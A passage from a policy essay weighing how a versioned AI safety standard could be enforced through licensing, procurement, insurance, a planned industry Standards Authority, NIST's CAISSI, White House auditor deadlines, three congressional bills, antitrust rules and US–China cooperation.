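Developers do care about more than money. Anthropic's pause on general releases presumably cost it a good deal. But a standard that depends on good intentions will have the least effect on the developers that most need it.

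### Substitutes for the dropped call

Governments, customers and insurers could each supply some of the missing pressure. Under a release cycle, they would also have to make developers adopt each new release.

| Substitute | How it could enforce a move to Release 2 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The regulator stops accepting Release 1 reports | Needs a new law and a competent regulator |
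| Market access | Governments or cloud companies refuse models without a current report | Misses models that developers use only internally |
| Procurement | Contracts require a report under the current release | Affects only developers that want those contracts |
| Insurance | Insurers charge more for cover under an old release | The worst losses could exceed any policy |
| Publicity | A public list shows which release each developer last used | Few people care about a version number |

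Phone makers follow mobile standards because a phone that doesn't can't connect to the network. Licensing would give AI developers the most similar incentive, since they couldn't legally sell their products without a licence. The regulator can also announce well in advance when Release 1 will expire. However, a faulty test could hold up every developer at once.

The cloud companies through which many businesses use AI models are the closest equivalent to network operators in controlling market access. They could require a current report without any new law. But enforcing that requirement would mean turning away products they profit from, since Google makes its own models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments don't have that conflict of interest, and the EU already keeps radio equipment that doesn't meet legal requirements off its market.

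Procurement is quicker to arrange than licensing, since a government department can require the current release of the standard in its next contract. But the standard has to be usable first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the procurement gate, third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's proposed federal framework all rely on methods that do not yet exist.

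Nuclear power offers a promising precedent for using insurance to hold companies to a standard. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute, INPO, to inspect and grade each other's plants, and the industry's mutual insurer came to use the grades in setting premiums. The operators had good reason to accept this, because a second accident anywhere might have closed them all. AI developers may be in a similar position after a disaster, but insurers still know little about AI losses. Karthik Ramakrishnan, head of the AI insurer Armilla AI, told the Linux Foundation that systems become easier to insure when people can assess them against credible, shared criteria. If he is right, insurance would do more to strengthen a good standard than to create one.

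The best case for publicity comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is believable because good researchers are scarce. It probably works for a practice that people can describe in a sentence, such as letting outside evaluators work inside the company. It would do much less to make a developer move from Release 2.0 to Release 2.1.

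Licensing is therefore the only substitute that could reliably enforce every new release. Procurement and insurance could apply some pressure in the meantime.

### The planned Standards Authority

As of December 2026, several organisations could run part of a release cycle, but none has both the expertise to write the tests and the power to enforce them.

In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test leading AI models before the public could use them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need world-class engineers and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

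Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had hoped for federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They then decided to proceed without the government and launch a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported. The authority would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

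The planned authority is patterned on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business because federal law requires firms that deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. No government agency would oversee the planned authority, and membership would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked a new release could leave. But the authority could probably produce a first release sooner than anyone else, since its founders already run most of the relevant tests on their own models.

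### Appia, CAISSI and the auditor deadline

The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in June, leaves the basic standards to bodies such as ISO and writes the testing criteria and guidelines that assessors need to apply them. It also plans to let companies reuse their suppliers' evidence of conformity. If a developer shows that its model conforms, a bank that builds a loan system on the model could use that evidence and test only the parts it added.

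This gives developers a commercial reason to take part, because customers would save money by choosing a model that comes with evidence. But the savings come from meeting business customers' ordinary requirements, and a bank has little reason to pay for testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The launch announcement mentions no penalty for developers that ignore the specifications. Anthropic and Meta are not among the initial members.

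The US government's centre for testing AI, which is part of NIST, now has its third name in about three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026) describes an executive order that rebranded AI as "super intelligence" across federal agencies, and the latest name change probably follows from that order.

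According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. It has relevant work under way, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about evaluating uplift, the extra help people get from AI. CAISSI has the technical knowledge to write a release and no commercial stake in the result. But it can't compel a developer to follow one, and its changes of name suggest that a new administration could also change its priorities halfway through a cycle.

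The White House has meanwhile set some dates. In September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December they agreed with the administration's AI task force to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

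The deadlines are short, but the auditors will start work a month before the companies have to finish the standards. An early start might help if the auditors comment on the drafts. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company will also write its own standards, so an outsider who reads six favourable audits won't know whether the six companies did the same thing. A shared release would give the auditors one text to audit against.

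### Three bills in Congress

Three bills could provide the missing power. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. This comparison comes mostly from Hashim and colleagues.

| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
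| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What developers must do | Meet safety standards set by the government | Get approval before each release | Follow rules on evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |

SAFE AI is the only one of these bills with a current Republican sponsor. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists sponsors from both parties for the original FRONTIER bill in July, but Obernolte, a Republican, is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's revised version.

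MONITOR's approval system would fit a release cycle well, because each approval could name the release that the developer used. But MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent verification organisations. If developers choose and pay their own verifiers, a verifier that applies a new release strictly may lose customers to one that doesn't. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a partial remedy in the July version, in which a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee the verifiers. The Under Secretary would also have 180 days to write minimum requirements for what developers' frameworks contain, but these would not set how safe a model must be.

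Government evaluators under SAFE AI would avoid this conflict and would test models before both internal use and public release. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, a November announcement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs promises civil penalties and a bill "built to adapt as the technology changes". SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This liability would increase s in the formula above, so more developers would comply without first being fined.

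SAFE AI's main problem is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the length of tasks that models can do keeps doubling every 129 days, it will grow about 19-fold in that time. Some delay is hard to avoid because the centre would need to hire evaluators and write the first release. But a test finished in the sixth month would be a year old when it became compulsory, and task length would have grown about sevenfold during that year. The centre should therefore settle definitions and report formats first and choose the tasks as late as possible.

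SAFE AI could also slow the growth itself, because it would let the centre limit how fast companies' models increase in capability, or what goes into developing them. If the doubling time doubled, the 19-fold growth would shrink to about 4-fold. Every release would then stay current for longer, which better committee procedures alone could not achieve.

### Who writes the rules?

The advocacy group ARI (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in telling Senate leaders that the government, not AI companies, should set binding standards. The groups fear that the leading developers will write tests they can easily pass. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His complaint raises the possibility that smaller rivals couldn't afford the tests.

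Some evidence supports the advocates' fear. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

One criticism of Anthropic's leaked draft also applies to the FRONTIER Act. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* objects in its headline that the rules apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. The July text in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk with nearly the same figures, though it counts serious injuries too. Amodei's November essay supports embedded evaluators and limits on AI that improves itself, so the leaked draft may not be the company's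 final position. Still, if Anthropic drafted a weak law while promoting itself as careful, a standards body that three developers control deserves some suspicion.

Gomez's worry is easier to address, because a law can exempt smaller companies. The July version of FRONTIER required only developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years to keep an independent verifier for continuous assessment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that this requirement covered roughly five companies.

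Developers' expertise is still hard to do without. They know which tools get the most out of their models, and they see dangerous behaviour months before outsiders do. A committee without them would probably make its tests too easy by accident. Companies also write the rules at 3GPP, but their interests differ. An operator that buys network equipment will resist a vague specification that suits the manufacturer, and a chip maker may oppose both. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell models and save money if a test is cheap. Appia has a better mix of members, since Mastercard and Siemens buy AI as well as build with it.

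Developers could reasonably help write the task sets and instructions, while people who don't sell models decide the thresholds and adopt each release. The committee would also have to limit how many votes one interest can bring. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with 230 new members to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. They won by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that packing the meeting in this way was not immune from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict trade unreasonably.

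Antitrust law could also discourage honest cooperation. Developers can probably agree on a common test lawfully if the process is open and fair, but agreeing to hold back models until they pass is riskier because it can look like rivals limiting supply. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) describes a proposal to let AI companies share information about security threats and coordinate their responses. *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (wtfvote.us, 2026) seems to list the same bill, under a formal title about sharing the risks of frontier models. Such a law would help a committee circulate details of a newly discovered attack between releases. It might not protect an agreement on thresholds, but a regulator could reduce that legal risk by adopting the thresholds itself.

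### Rivals in the same room

3GPP's seven partner organisations come from Europe, the United States, China, India, South Korea and Japan, which has two. Engineers from Huawei and ZTE negotiate with engineers from Ericsson, Nokia, Qualcomm and Samsung. In 2016 they argued over which error-correcting codes 5G should use. Huawei favoured polar codes, and Qualcomm favoured LDPC codes. The group chose LDPC for the data and polar codes for the control signals that manage the connection.

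This cooperation survived a political conflict. In 2019 the United States restricted exports of technology to Huawei, and some American companies became unsure whether they could still discuss technical details in meetings that Huawei attended. A year later the Commerce Department changed its rules to let them share technology when writing standards, because the government had decided that they would lose influence if they stayed away.

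No Chinese developer belongs to the planned Standards Authority, Appia's initial membership or the White House accord. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments announced in December. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, but needs the United States and China on board. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would give the two countries at least a small channel.

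A standards body can test some Chinese models without their developers' help. NIST reports that in April the US centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download. But a standards body can't make a developer outside the system adopt a safeguard, or recall weights that people have already copied. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps it found in Britain's arrangements. Licensing and procurement would have little effect on a free model that people run on their own computers, but the companies that host such models for customers would be easier to reach.

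Including Chinese developers in an AI safety committee would be harder than including Huawei in 3GPP. Telephone companies on both sides wanted one specification because it let them sell in each other's markets, while many AI models sell well without a common standard. Phone specifications are also public, but a committee testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks would have to keep its tasks secret. Neither government would want the other to see its best tasks. American and Chinese institutes could agree on definitions, a report format and a procedure for reporting incidents, while each kept its own private task sets. They could check that the two sets were about equally difficult by running both on the same open models.
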